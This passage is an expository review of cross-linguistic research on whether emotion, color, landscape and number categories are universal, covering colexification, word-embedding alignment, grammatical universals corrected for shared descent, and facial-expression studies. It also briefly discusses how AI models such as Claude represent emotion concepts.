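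Some of this disagreement may come from sparse data. If few word lists for a family include a word for envy, its network will have few links to envy, and links that were never recorded cannot match those in another family's network. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only pairs of families that resembled each other more than chance would predict. The averages rose to 0.22 for emotions and 0.41 for colors, though selecting pairs this way was bound to raise them. For emotions, only 57 of 190 pairs qualified. The data could not distinguish the resemblance between the other 133 pairs from chance, which could mean that those families divide up emotions quite differently, or only that their networks were too sparse to tell.

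Tjuka and colleagues found related problems in a 2020 release of the same database. Only 1,674 of its 3,156 language varieties had words for at least 250 concepts. The release also listed "blue or green" as a separate concept, so a language like Vietnamese did not count as using one word for blue and green. If the earlier data had the same fault, it could have distorted the color scores in either direction. The gap between 0.09 and 0.35 is unlikely to be entirely an artifact, because it is wide and remained when Jackson and colleagues compared equal numbers of color and emotion concepts, but the exact figures are less reliable than the ordering.

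Language families that are geographically close tended to have more similar emotion clusters. The correlation between distance and agreement was −0.26, so distance accounts for about 7% of the variation between pairs. Jackson and colleagues attribute the link to borrowing and common ancestry, which can also make a category look universal when it has merely spread widely. Comparisons of how words are used in text give a different result for which parts of the vocabulary agree best, because they cover every context in which a word appears.

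### Pleasant or unpleasant, calm or agitated

Despite the disagreement, Jackson and colleagues found a shared pattern. They asked 200 people online to rate each emotion concept on six scales: valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is), activation (how much it rouses the body), dominance, certainty, sociality, and whether the emotion makes a person approach or avoid something. They then used the ratings in a statistical model to predict which concepts belonged to the same cluster in each language family. To see how much each scale contributed, they removed it and measured how much worse the model fit.

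| Scale removed | Average loss of fit (AIC points) |
|---|---|
| Valence | 323.5 |
| Activation | 208.8 |
| Approach or avoidance | 35.8 |
| Certainty | 30.3 |
| Dominance | 26.2 |
| Sociality | 7.4 |

Valence mattered most in 13 of the 19 families for which the model worked, and activation mattered most in the other six. The ratings came from a small group of internet users, yet they helped predict which emotions share a word in language families across the world, which would be hard to explain if valence were a local idea.

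This fits with the low agreement scores. In the Tai-Kadai languages of Southeast Asia and southern China, anxiety is closest to fear. In the Austroasiatic languages, several of which are spoken nearby, it is closer to grief and regret. All four emotions are unpleasant, so both families still group anxiety with other bad feelings. There are exceptions to this separation of good and bad feelings, such as Austronesian languages that have one word for pity and love.

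The test may have inflated the contributions of valence and activation, because the model had to distinguish clusters of emotions from five neutral concepts, such as "ordinary" and "indifferent", which are by definition neither very pleasant nor very rousing. The researchers also tested only dimensions that psychologists had already proposed, so they could not have discovered a new one that matters in only one part of the world.

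### What a learner without a body would find

The landscape clusters appear to follow material and physical contact. Seas, lakes and rivers are all water and flow into one another, and a mountain is largely stone. A machine that analyzed samples chemically would find these connections without any experience of drinking or climbing. Youn and colleagues attribute the clusters to universal features of human cognition and language use, but the physical world could explain their data equally well. Other links depend on the observer. The sun and moon look alike from the ground because they are bright discs of nearly the same apparent size, but one is a star and the other a ball of rock, and their temperatures would give no reason to pair them.

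Valence and activation seem to come from the learner. Jackson and colleagues connect both with the systems that keep a body's internal state, such as its temperature or energy supply, within livable limits. A body that must regulate itself has a use for signals that things are going well or badly and for ways to mobilize energy. A learner with nothing to keep in balance could study rivers and rocks without needing either dimension. On this account, the agreement among people is learner-driven, even though it extends to every language family the researchers could test. A robot that had to protect its battery and avoid overheating might develop something comparable because it would share that need.

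The answer changes if the learner has to predict people. People's feelings are then part of its environment, and whether someone is pleased or upset, calm or agitated, helps predict much of what they do next. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) argues that language models benefit from representing such differences because they learn to predict human text, and an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one.

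Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such representations in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters with each of 171 emotions, recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories, and computed a typical pattern of activity for each emotion. The patterns differed most along a direction that correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence. The direction with the next-largest differences correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, another word for activation. The model therefore arranged emotions much as people do, even though it has no body. Artificially strengthening some of the patterns changed which activities the model preferred, so it uses these patterns.

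The valence result is better supported than the one for arousal. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) found an arrangement that matched human ratings in 36 of the 42 layers of one open model and 17 of the 32 layers of another. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), the correlation with arousal depended on which model had written the stories. It was at most 0.21 with one set of stories and at least 0.43 with another.

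None of these models discovered valence independently, because they learned from text by people who already organize their emotion words this way. Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised by the arrangement and expected much simpler methods to recover something similar. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tried one such method on stories that each conveyed an emotion without naming it. He used word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each word by the contexts in which it occurs, and averaged them over all the words in a story. When he compared a story about a given emotion with one about another, he could use the averages to pick out the right one about 84 to 88% of the time. Much of the structure is thus available in human word use, without a model having to reason about a character's state of mind.

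Having the concept of an emotion also differs from having the emotion. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that Claude's emotion representations alter its output but don't reorganize attention, decision speed and motivation, as emotions do in animals. A learner can therefore acquire the human concept of fear as an observer, much as a doctor can understand a disease she has never had.

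A better test of convergence would use a machine that learned to predict people's behavior from video and sound, with no words. It would probably find activation quickly, because an agitated person moves faster, breathes harder and speaks louder, and each of these signs indicates much the same thing. Valence would take longer, since cheering and furious shouting can look alike for a moment, but it would show in what people return to and what they avoid. The machine would have much less reason to group grief with regret, as Persian does, or with anxiety, as Dargwa does, unless the behavior of the people it watched reflected how their language groups emotions.

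## Word meanings compared through text in dozens of languages

Dictionaries list a word's meanings, but text also shows how often people use each meaning and which words usually surround it. Word embeddings capture these patterns by representing each word as a list of numbers. "Cat" and "dog" occur in similar contexts, so their lists are similar. Researchers usually measure this similarity by treating the lists as vectors and taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if the words are unrelated.

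Researchers check whether words that are close together in the English embedding have translations that are close together in the French one. They can't compare an English word's list of numbers directly with a French word's, because the algorithm builds each language's embedding separately, and numbers in the same position in the two lists are unrelated.

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared the meanings of words for 1,010 everyday concepts in 41 languages. They took the translations from a database of Northern Eurasian languages and used word embeddings built from each language's Wikipedia. For every concept and pair of languages, they calculated semantic alignment, a score for how similarly a word and its translation relate to other words.

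### The neighbors of "beautiful"

To compare "beautiful" with the French *beau*, the researchers found the 100 words in their English list that were closest to "beautiful". Words near the top included "colorful" (similarity .55), "love" (.53) and "delicate" (.51). They translated each neighbor into French and looked up the translation's similarity to *beau*, which was .22 for *multicolore*, .32 for *aimer* and .20 for *fin*. Then they correlated the English similarities with the French ones.

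The correlation is lower because the French similarities dropped by different amounts; a uniform drop would not have affected it. The French words for "rich" and "sad" are about as close to *beau* as the English words are to "beautiful", while the French word for "colorful" is .33 further away, so the order of the neighbors changes.

The researchers then repeated the procedure from the French side. The closest neighbors of *beau* include the words for brother, father, son and uncle, none of which is especially close to "beautiful" in English. These words are probably close to *beau* because French uses it in its names for in-laws, such as *beau-frère* for a brother-in-law. The alignment of two words is the average of the correlations in both directions. It is low for "beautiful" and *beau* but high for "Tuesday" and the Danish *tirsdag*, because the neighbors of both are the other days, the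 parts of the day and the months, in much the same order.

The score measures how similarly words are used, so French and English could get a low score for "beautiful" even if their speakers admired exactly the same faces and sunsets. French also uses its word for "beautiful" in names for relatives, such as "belle-mère" (mother-in-law), and that is enough to lower the score.

The score has some connection with what people think words mean. It correlated at .33 with people's ratings of how well 201 Dutch and English words translate each other, and at .29 with similar ratings for 192 Japanese and English pairs. It thus accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in ratings between individual pairs. Averaging the Dutch and English data within 15 domains, such as animals or the body, raised the correlation to .60, so the method is a better guide to whole domains than to single words.

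### Numbers at the top, feathers near the bottom

If words simply label things that everyone can see, then words for common animals, objects and natural features should align best. Thompson and colleagues found something different:

| Words | Average alignment |
|---|---|
| The best-aligned words, for numbers, time and close kin | .49 to .84 |
| food | .42 |
| wind | .38 |
| dog | .37 |
| sad | .32 |
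| water | .28 |
| move | .14 |
| feather, branch | .12 |

These figures look low partly because the method is noisy. When Thompson and colleagues compared embeddings from two collections of English text, the average alignment was only .53. By that standard, "food" and "dog" align rather well across languages.

Between two collections of English text, scores for individual words range from .98 for "thirty" to 0 for "rustle". "Rustle" almost certainly means the same thing in both collections, so the zero must come from differences in what the texts contain or from too few examples. The same could be true of the .12 for "feather" between languages. To tell whether that score reflects a difference between languages, one would have to compare it with the score for "feather" between two collections of English, not with the average for all words.

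Concreteness, or how directly people can experience a thing through the senses, had no detectable relationship with alignment. Thompson and colleagues suggest that internal structure matters more. A few dimensions, such as sex and generation, organize the words for close relatives. A counting system gives "five" and "ten" the same relation as *cinco* and *diez*, while no such system determines how "branch" relates to other words.

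The researchers also compared alignment with 92 non-linguistic traits of the societies that speak these languages, such as marriage customs and political organization. Languages of more similar cultures had better-aligned words, even after they allowed for geographic distance and shared linguistic history. The link was clearest for food and drink, time, animals and the body. They detected no link for motion, basic actions, emotion or cognition.

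### Why concreteness mattered in one study and not the other

Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, reached the opposite conclusion about concreteness. They compared 35 languages using two kinds of text. One was again Wikipedia, and the other was 38,500 short essays that learners of English had written for a language test, with equal numbers from native speakers of each language.

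The essays avoid two problems with Wikipedia. Everyone wrote in English, so no words had to be matched across languages, and everyone answered one of the same 28 questions. Word frequencies were also similar across groups (the typical rank correlation was .84), so the groups probably wrote about broadly the same things. If Greek speakers still link English words differently from Japanese speakers, the Greek speakers may be carrying over associations from Greek.

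The researchers sorted words into ten groups, from the most abstract to the most concrete. Within each group, they measured the similarity of every pair of words in every language and checked how well the languages agreed. The languages agreed more on the more concrete groups, with a correlation between concreteness and agreement of .82 for Wikipedia and .78 for the essays.

Those correlations are less impressive than they look, because each is calculated from only ten group averages. Averaging over hundreds of words removes most of the variation between individual words, so concreteness could predict the averages very well and still predict the values for individual words poorly.

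Lewis and colleagues also checked whether the effect of concreteness arose simply because concrete words occur in more uniform contexts. They mixed essays from all 35 groups into new collections and repeated the analysis, and the effect disappeared. This is some evidence against that explanation, but the mixed collections agreed almost perfectly at every level of concreteness, which left little room for any effect to appear.

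The studies probably reached conflicting results mainly because they compared different words. Thompson and colleagues used a list of basic vocabulary that leans toward concrete words, and many of its abstract words belong to the tightly organized domains of number and time. Lewis and colleagues drew about 10,000 words evenly from the full range of concreteness, so their sample includes many more words like "injustice".

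A made-up example shows how much the share of number words could matter. Suppose that concrete words have an average alignment of .30, ordinary abstract words .20 and number words .70. If one abstract word in five is a number, the abstract words average (.70 + 4 × .20) / 5 = .30, and concreteness seems to make no difference. If only one in fifty is a number, they average .21, well below the concrete words.

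An unsigned analysis notebook, *concreteness analyses*, supports this explanation. It applies the measure from the 2023 study to about 600 words from the 2020 study. The two measures correlate at .31 on those words, and neither is related to concreteness, so changing the measure does not restore the effect. However, the notebook compares individual words, where the effect would be harder to detect than in group averages.

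Lewis and colleagues found another pattern that matters more for convergence. They used an algorithm to group words into clusters of related meaning. Relations within a cluster, such as how close "earth" is to "sun", were more similar across languages than relations between clusters, such as how close astronomy is to religion. The average difference in correlation was .058 for the essays and .038 for Wikipedia, and it grew when the researchers used more and smaller clusters.

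They had expected this because the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and a colleague had observed that feathers, wings and beaks occur together in the world. Writers in any language tend to mention these together when they describe a bird, but nothing about birds determines whether people also associate them in writing with freedom or the soul. This fits the natural abstraction hypothesis quite well. But clusters for spiritual agents and human tragedies also agreed across languages, and it is much less obvious that these follow structure outside human life.

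### Thirteen dimensions from neuroscience

The choice of comparison words affects the result. In *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026) therefore based their choice on 13 dimensions for which neuroscientists have found distinct patterns of brain activity. Seven concern the senses and movement: color, shape, taste, smell, sound, touch and bodily action. The others are time, space, number, thinking, emotion and social life.

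The researchers represented each dimension by a handful of words. To place "rose" on the color dimension, for example, they averaged its similarity to words such as "red" and "blue". They gave every concept 13 numbers in each language, one per dimension, and could then compare these numbers across 53 languages.

Mean agreement between languages was 0.63. It was 0.33 when the comparison used each concept's 100 nearest neighbors, as Thompson and colleagues had done, 0.35 when it used common descriptive features such as "is round", and 0.42 when it used all the other words on the list. These means are on a scale that stretches high correlations, so 0.63 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about .56, and the others to between .32 and .40.

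Fu and colleagues found more agreement using all the words than using only the nearest neighbors, which can be reconciled with Lewis and colleagues' finding of more agreement within clusters than between them. Fu and colleagues point out that their comparison with all words includes those within a word's own domain, while the earlier comparison between clusters left them out. Using all the words also makes agreement easier to reach. Embeddings in any two languages will place "cow" closer to "horse" than to "Tuesday", and a method that looks only at the nearest neighbors of "cow" doesn't count that agreement. Scores from different studies are therefore not comparable unless the researchers chose the comparison words in the same way.

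Averaging over groups of words might also raise agreement by itself, since it smooths out the oddities of any one word. To test this, Fu and colleagues sorted 100 random words into 13 groups by similarity and used those groups as dimensions, repeating the process 10,000 times. Only about one random set in 200 produced as much agreement as the neuroscientific dimensions, so those dimensions capture something that random groupings generally don't. The other three measures did not stand out from the random sets in this way, so the margin over random sets is a better gauge of what neuroscience added than the gap between 0.63 and 0.33.

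The random sets are still a fairly weak comparison, because nobody chose them to make sense. A stronger test would use 13 dimensions picked with equal care for another reason, such as their importance in physics or trade.

The researchers also asked 253 people in eight countries, each with a different language, to rate 207 basic words on the same dimensions. About 66% of the variation in ratings followed a pattern that everyone shared, and about 4% was specific to a language. This is more direct evidence about concepts than any comparison of texts, though many of the questions must have been easy, since almost everyone would agree that "red" has to do with color and "two" with number.

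Fu and colleagues attribute the agreement to the human brain. If they are right, the agreement is partly learner-driven, and nothing would lead a machine without taste or smell to organize foods the way people do. But people may have brain areas for time, space and number because any creature that moves around has to deal with them, and in that case a robot that moves around would have to deal with them too.

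### Climate and culture

Fu and colleagues found that climate predicted the differences between languages along the 13 dimensions better than geography, linguistic history or culture did. In 29 languages with complete data, a standardized measure of each factor's separate contribution was 0.28 for climate, 0.22 for linguistic history, 0.07 for culture and 0.05 for geography. The last two were too small to distinguish from zero.

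This is weak evidence against the earlier finding that culture matters. Meteorologists have measured temperature and rainfall well nearly everywhere. Fu and colleagues took their cultural distances from the 2020 study, in which Thompson and colleagues had filled many gaps in ethnographic records with statistical estimates that were right 74% of the time in tests. Places with similar climates also tend to have similar cultures, and climatic and cultural distances correlated at .59 in 28 of the languages that Lewis and colleagues studied. When a regression includes two correlated causes and one is badly measured, the estimated effect of the other tends to include some of its effect.

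The result for culture also depended on the text. When Fu and colleagues used embeddings from Wikipedia and film subtitles instead of Wikipedia and web pages, culture's contribution rose to 0.22 and was clearly above zero, though climate remained the strongest predictor. They warn that all their languages come from societies that have modernized to some degree, which may exaggerate climate's role and understate culture's.

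Their explanation is that climate shapes what people see, smell and touch. In the main analysis, however, climate predicted differences on every dimension except shape, including non-sensory ones such as number and social life. If climate acted only through the senses, we would expect strong effects on sensory dimensions and weak ones elsewhere. The broad effect suggests that climate may partly be a proxy for something else, such as how people make a living.

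### Why dictionaries and texts disagree about culture

Youn and colleagues detected no effect of region or environment on landscape terms. To check whether their own choice of languages and concepts explained why their result differed, Thompson and colleagues built a second alignment score from colexification. This score had no detectable relationship with cultural similarity, so the two methods gave different answers even when the same researchers used both.

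One reason is that colexification ignores frequency. Two languages may each have a word that means both "water" and "river", but if speakers of one use it for rivers every day and speakers of the other do so only in old songs, the word will appear in different contexts in their texts even though the dictionary entries match. Conversely, an obsolete meaning listed in only one language's dictionary can make the entries differ when current use is nearly the same.

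Colexification also records past changes in meaning. When a word's meaning shifts, the word normally has both the old and the new meaning for a time. *Inductive Learning of Concept Embeddings from Cross-Linguistic Colexification Patterns with Textual Attributes* (2026) concludes that networks of meanings linked by shared words encode the common pathways of change. Meanings might well change along similar paths everywhere, because people find the same things related, while present-day use differs between cultures.

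A third reason is statistical. *Partial Colexifications Improve Concept Embeddings* (2025) explains that any single language supplies only a few colexifications, and that the networks become dense only when researchers pool many languages. Comparisons between small groups of languages can therefore easily miss a real effect of culture. Jackson and colleagues used nearly 2,500 languages and did detect an effect of distance.

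Lewis and colleagues came closest to settling the matter by applying embeddings to the same 22 landscape concepts that Youn and colleagues used. For 20 of the 22 concepts, the relations between the words were clearly more similar in languages spoken closer together. The effect was modest, with correlations between distance and similarity no stronger than −.27.

Embeddings are a better guide than colexification to how people use words now. The colexification score explained 6.5 times less of the variation in the Dutch and English translation ratings than embeddings did, or under 2%. So the lack of a cultural effect in the dictionary data is weak evidence that landscape words mean the same everywhere. But differences in use do not show that speakers have different concepts of water or stone, just as the use of "beau" and "belle" in French words for in-laws does not show that the French have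 a different concept of beauty.

### What can raise or lower the scores

*Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) warns that differences in subject matter, genre, style or period between collections of text can change a word's embedding in ways unrelated to language or culture. If one Wikipedia has many articles about bird species and another has many about fashion, "feather" will have different neighbors in each.

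Thompson and colleagues reply that noise of this kind should be random, whereas the differences they found followed culture, history and geography. This pattern rules out pure noise, but the differences could still come from what people write about, because neighboring countries are likely to write about the same rulers, football clubs and dishes. The learners' essays are better evidence because everyone had the same questions, though a Nigerian and a Korean who both write about family meals will still describe different meals.

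Overlapping content can also raise the scores. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan noted in *Quantifying Semantic Alignment Across Languages*, a forerunner of the 2020 study, that some pairs of Wikipedias, such as the Spanish and Portuguese, have more similar content than others. Editors translate many articles from other languages, and film subtitles in different languages are often translations of the same script. If a French article was translated from English, the agreement between the two versions comes from copying rather than convergence. In some smaller Wikipedias, programs have written most of the articles.

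Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, compared the relations among 196 basic concepts in 81 languages, using two models trained on many languages at once. They had excluded languages whose Wikipedia was mostly machine-generated, and others after further checks. Words they called sociocultural, which include those for numerals, time, color and material culture, agreed more across languages than words for nature and motion. In one model, the average correlation between languages was about .13 for sociocultural words and .08 for nature and motion words. In the other, the averages were about .08 and .02.

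The ordering agrees with that of Thompson and colleagues, but the correlations are too low to be good evidence of how much speakers differ. The researchers gave the models single words outside any sentence, which probably added noise. They predict that people's judgments will show the same contrast between the two groups, but nobody has tested this yet.

### Agreement about invented things

The best-aligned words in the 2020 study include number words, which are among the clearest human inventions in the vocabulary. Nothing in nature requires people to count in tens, but once a community adopts a base-ten system, that system determines how its number words relate to one another. Any two communities that use base ten will therefore have number words that nearly match in meaning.

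Number words from 50 upward align less well between languages that build them in different ways. French speakers, for example, call eighty *quatre-vingts*, or "four twenties". Irregular Danish numbers, such as *halvfjerds* (seventy), which goes back to three and a half twenties, align slightly worse than the rest. Hungarian *hét* is also an outlier because it means both "seven" and "week".

Some of what these words express is surely world-driven. Eight stones and two stones make ten for any learner that can count, and Kulveit expects even aliens to have arithmetic. But a learner that counted in eights would have no reason to treat thirty as a round number.

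Words for time mix the two kinds of structure even more closely. "Day" and "week" are both among the best-aligned words. A machine with only a light sensor would detect the day, which follows the earth's rotation, but not the week, which is a custom that spread from one society to another. A machine that monitored a city's traffic or electricity use would easily detect the week, because people organize their lives around it. That machine would reach a human concept without copying the word, but only because its data recorded human behavior.

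An alignment score, whether high or low, therefore does not by itself show whether a category is world-driven. A feather is a distinctive physical structure that biologists anywhere could recognize, yet its alignment score is only .12, perhaps only because people write about feathers in connection with different things, such as pillows, hats or rituals.

The embeddings are also a small experiment on artificial learners, because each comes from an algorithm that started with no concepts and learned from text alone. Each study usually used the same algorithm for every language, so most of the disagreement must come from the text. Average agreement was only .53 even between two collections of English, and for most everyday words it was lower still between languages. Agreement was highest for things like numbers and days of the week, where the people who wrote the texts had already adopted a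 common system.

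## Proposed universals retested for shared descent and contact

The word-meaning studies counted agreement across dozens or even thousands of languages, but a hundred languages that agree do not provide a hundred independent pieces of evidence. Spanish, French and Italian share many features because all three descend from Latin, and neighboring languages borrow from one another. The statistician Francis Galton raised this objection in 1888, when the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of customs across many societies. Researchers now call it Galton's problem.

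Suppose that 100 languages from four families each use one word for both hand and arm, and that any language has an even chance of doing so by accident. If the languages were independent, the chance that all of them would do so would be about 1 in 10^30, and the agreement would need some other explanation. But if each family's ancestor had the trait and passed it down, there are at most four independent observations, and the chance is at least 1 in 16. If one family borrowed the trait from another, only three remain, and the chance rises to 1 in 8.

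Shared history can also create false links between traits. Suppose two of the four families have trait A, and the same two have trait B. The two traits then go together perfectly across the 100 languages. But if the two families with each trait were picked at random, the same two would be picked for both traits one time in six.

### How a model can allow for history

One remedy is to compare only languages with little shared history, but this discards most of the data. Statistical models can use all the languages and estimate how much similarity history alone would produce. *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses* (Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues, 2025) used such models to retest 191 proposed universals of grammar. The proposals came from an archive of more than 2,000, and the data came from Grambank, a database of 195 grammatical features in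 2,430 languages.

Each proposal has the form "if a language has X, it also has Y". For example, languages that put both the subject and the object before the verb usually have postpositions, which are like English prepositions but follow the noun. Japanese fits this pattern.

The researchers began with a regression, which in simplified form is

log-odds that a language has X = a + b·Y + tree + place

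Here Y is 1 if the language has that feature and 0 otherwise. The tree term takes similar values in languages that split recently, and the place term takes similar values in languages spoken near each other. If X and Y occur together only because one large family happened to have both, the tree term can account for that, and b stays near zero. A universal passed if zero fell outside the 95% credible interval for b, the range that contains b with 95% probability according to the model. Nobody knows the exact family tree of the world's languages, so the researchers ran the analysis on 100 plausible trees.

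They then tested how the features had changed over time. One proposed universal, for example, is that languages with the order "houses three" also have the order "houses white". In one model, the two orders change independently. In another, the rate at which one changes depends on the state of the other, so a language with "houses three" and "white houses" might soon lose one of them. They counted a universal as supported only if the evidence strongly favored the second model.

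Without any correction for history, 174 of the 191 universals (91%) had statistical support. Correcting for descent and location left 89, and the test of change over time left 60, or 31%. The survivors were mostly of two kinds:

| Kind of universal | Tested | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: a rarer feature implies a commoner one in the same domain | 30 | 24 (80%) |
| Narrow word order: one word order implies another | 65 | 24 (37%) |
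| Broad word order: a word order goes with some other feature of grammar | 72 | 8 (11%) |
| Other, mostly links between the forms of words | 24 | 4 (17%) |

One well-supported hierarchical universal is that a language with case endings on nouns also marks case on some pronouns. English is consistent with it, since "he" becomes "him" as an object while "dog" stays the same. The retests found little support for sweeping claims such as the proposal that a language with only suffixes has postpositions and one with only prefixes has prepositions.

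The other 131 proposals could still be true. Some effects may be too weak for the data to reveal, and the correction can remove real ones. If a language family has kept a pattern for 5,000 years because children find it easy to learn, the model may attribute the pattern to inheritance. The method also cannot test a feature that every language has, because it compares languages that have the feature with languages that lack it. All languages might have such a feature because people need it, or because they inherited it from a single distant ancestor.

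For the surviving hierarchical and narrow word-order universals, languages tended to change toward the predicted combination of features faster than away from it. The same combinations evolved repeatedly in different families and regions, much as Kulveit's sharks and dolphins evolved the same shape. Verkerk and colleagues suggest that common cognitive and communicative pressures caused this, though they cannot tell from their data which ones. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, where several of them work, describes such patterns as good evidence of a fit with human processing and learning biases. On that reading the patterns are learner-driven, and a machine with a different memory would be less likely to favor them.

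### What carries over from grammar to categories

The retest covered only grammatical universals, such as those about the order of adjectives and nouns. It left out universals of meaning, such as those about whether speakers distinguish trees from shrubs, because Grambank has no data on them. We therefore can't infer that a third of proposed universal categories would survive.

The warning about raw counts does carry over. About half of the universals that looked sound in the uncorrected analysis lost their support once the model accounted for descent and location. Categories such as the week also spread through inheritance and contact, so a survey that counted each society separately would greatly overstate the evidence that people naturally divide time into weeks.

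Comparisons between AI models have the same problem. If ten language models were trained on much the same web pages, their agreement about a concept may count as little more than one observation. Networks that share an architecture and a training method could also agree for that reason, even when their data differ.

### Narrow samples

Correcting for shared descent cannot help if researchers test only a narrow group of people. *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) pointed out that behavioral scientists routinely make claims about all humans from samples drawn entirely from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Its review of comparative studies found substantial variation between populations. Neuroanthropology's *We agree it's WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?* (2010) highlights a more controversial part of the argument,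 that WEIRD participants tend to be outliers on many of the traits that vary, including visual perception and ideas of fairness. If so, WEIRD samples are a poor guide even to what is typical.

*Over-reliance on English hinders cognitive science* (Blasi, Henrich and colleagues, 2022) describes a further bias: English-speaking scientists mostly study other English speakers, which has led to premature claims of universality. For instance, researchers widely assumed that language reflects a biological ranking of the senses, with sight the easiest to put into words, then hearing, touch, taste and smell. A study of 20 languages measured how far speakers agreed on names for what they perceived with each sense. It found 13 different rankings, and only the English one matched the predicted ranking better than chance.

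Another of their examples is the tendency of children who learn English to extend a new word to things of the same shape. Psychologists had proposed that all humans can readily use shape as a basis for meaning from about the age of two, but this preference may not arise in children who learn Tsimane, a language of Bolivia. English-speaking children with hearing loss also show less of it than hearing children, even after researchers control for vocabulary size. Both groups see objects of the same shapes, so sight alone does not explain the preference, and experience of language seems to strengthen it.

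A universal proposed from a narrow sample of languages is more likely to be false, but it may still be true. Verkerk and colleagues found no tendency for universals first proposed from small or geographically biased samples to fare worse in the retest. Linguists proposed many of the best-supported universals in the 1960s and 1970s, often from a few languages, mainly Eurasian.

### Agreement that the task creates

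The answers that researchers offer participants can also produce agreement. The best-known case is facial expressions, which ranked high on lists of human universals for decades.

The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen tried to rule out contact by testing the Fore of Papua New Guinea, who, according to Ekman (1993), could not have learned what facial expressions mean from the media. The researchers told each adult a short story and asked which of three photographs matched it. In the story for fear, a person sits alone and unarmed in a house while a wild pig stands in the doorway and will not leave.

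Penn State's textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reproduces the 1971 results, in which Fore adults chose the expected face 86 to 100% of the time for the happy story and 82 to 87% for the angry story. Guessing would give 33%. Ekman (1972) wrote in *Cross-Cultural Communication Through Nonverbal Behavior*, a report to the American military agency that funded the work, that the research had "conclusively settled a controversial issue".

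When neither of the other two photographs showed surprise, 64 to 87% of the adults chose the fearful face, but only 28 to 52% did when one of them showed surprise. A single figure for how well the Fore recognize fear would therefore mean little unless it was reported with the alternatives they were shown.

A participant who could tell only whether a face looks pleasant or unpleasant would always get the happy story right when offered happiness, disgust and anger. All 36 Fore adults who had this choice did. Offered fear, anger and happiness for the story about the pig, she could rule out the happy face but would have to guess between the other two, so she would be right half the time. The Fore were right 86% of the time, so they must have used more than pleasantness. They may have recognized fear, or they may have worked out from the story what a person would do on seeing a pig in the doorway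 and looked for a face with wide, staring eyes.

Gendron, Crivelli and Barrett (2018), in *Universality Reconsidered*, list several ways that choosing from given options raises agreement about which emotion a face shows. Participants can eliminate options they used for earlier faces, or choose by how pleasant or agitated a face looks. The stories used to describe the emotions may even teach participants the researchers' concepts. Support for universal recognition of emotions weakens considerably when people answer in their own words.

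Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014), in *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, gave some participants no options to choose from. They tested the Himba, who herd goats and cattle in northwestern Namibia, and visitors to a science museum in Boston. Each participant sorted 36 photographs into piles so that everyone in a pile felt the same emotion. The photographs showed six people, each posing anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral face. Half the participants sorted freely, and half heard words for these six states in their own language before and during the task.

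Americans who sorted freely separated happy, angry, fearful and neutral faces but mixed sad faces with disgusted ones. Americans given emotion words separated all six kinds of face. Himba who sorted freely grouped the smiling faces together and the wide-eyed ones together, but did not separate scowls, pouts and wrinkled noses. The words changed this only slightly. When the researchers asked what was in each pile, Americans mostly named emotions, such as sadness, while the Himba more often described actions, such as laughing or looking at something.

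Even the "free" sorting was partly directed, because the researchers repeated the instruction to sort by feeling after some Himba participants (fewer than a quarter) at first appeared to group the photographs by the person in them. Grouping by person is a sensible way to sort faces, but it would have produced no evidence about emotion.

The study is strong evidence that the six categories are not obvious from the faces alone, since even the Americans did not find all six without help. It is weaker evidence that words create the categories. The researchers scored how consistently people grouped faces posed for the same emotion. The average was about 54% without the words and 59% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between the two cultures was much larger, at 67% for Americans and 50% for the Himba.

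Ekman noted, however, that Carroll Izard had found agreement across cultures for most emotions even when people chose their own words. Those cultures were literate, so contact and schooling might explain some of the agreement.

When the task changes, agreement across societies holds up best on the broad distinction between pleasant and unpleasant expressions. According to Gendron, Crivelli and Barrett, the Himba, the Hadza of Tanzania and the Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea rarely confused the two, whatever the task. Trobrianders' ratings of how pleasant and how aroused faces looked also largely matched American ratings, although the two groups disagreed about which emotions the faces showed. For example, Trobrianders consistently took the wide-eyed, gasping face that Americans call fear as a sign that someone was about to attack. These results fit the finding that valence and activation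 organize emotion words in many language families, while the finer groupings vary.

### Agreement that noise hides

Shared descent, contact, narrow samples and ready-made answers all tend to make categories look more universal than they are. Noisy measurement has the opposite effect. A standard formula shows how much agreement it can hide:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability in group A × reliability in group B)

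Reliability here is the correlation researchers would get if they measured the same group twice. Suppose two communities have identical categories, so that the true correlation is 1, but reliability is 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The observed correlation would be about 0.49, and a reader who ignored reliability might conclude that the communities share only some of their categories.

This matters most for the people researchers have studied least. Someone who has never sorted photographs of strangers for a visiting scientist may do it less consistently than a museum visitor in Boston, even if both see the same emotions. Gendron and colleagues reply that the Himba have done well in other demanding psychological tests and that their sorting had a clear structure as a group. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, though it may explain part of it. Free answers can also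 understate what people perceive, because someone who describes a face as "looking at something" may also have noticed that it looks afraid.

Methods that guard against false universals can cause researchers to miss real ones. Correcting for shared descent leaves fewer independent observations, which makes a weak universal harder to detect. Open-ended tasks avoid imposing the researchers' categories on participants, but they usually produce noisier data.

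### Groups that never met

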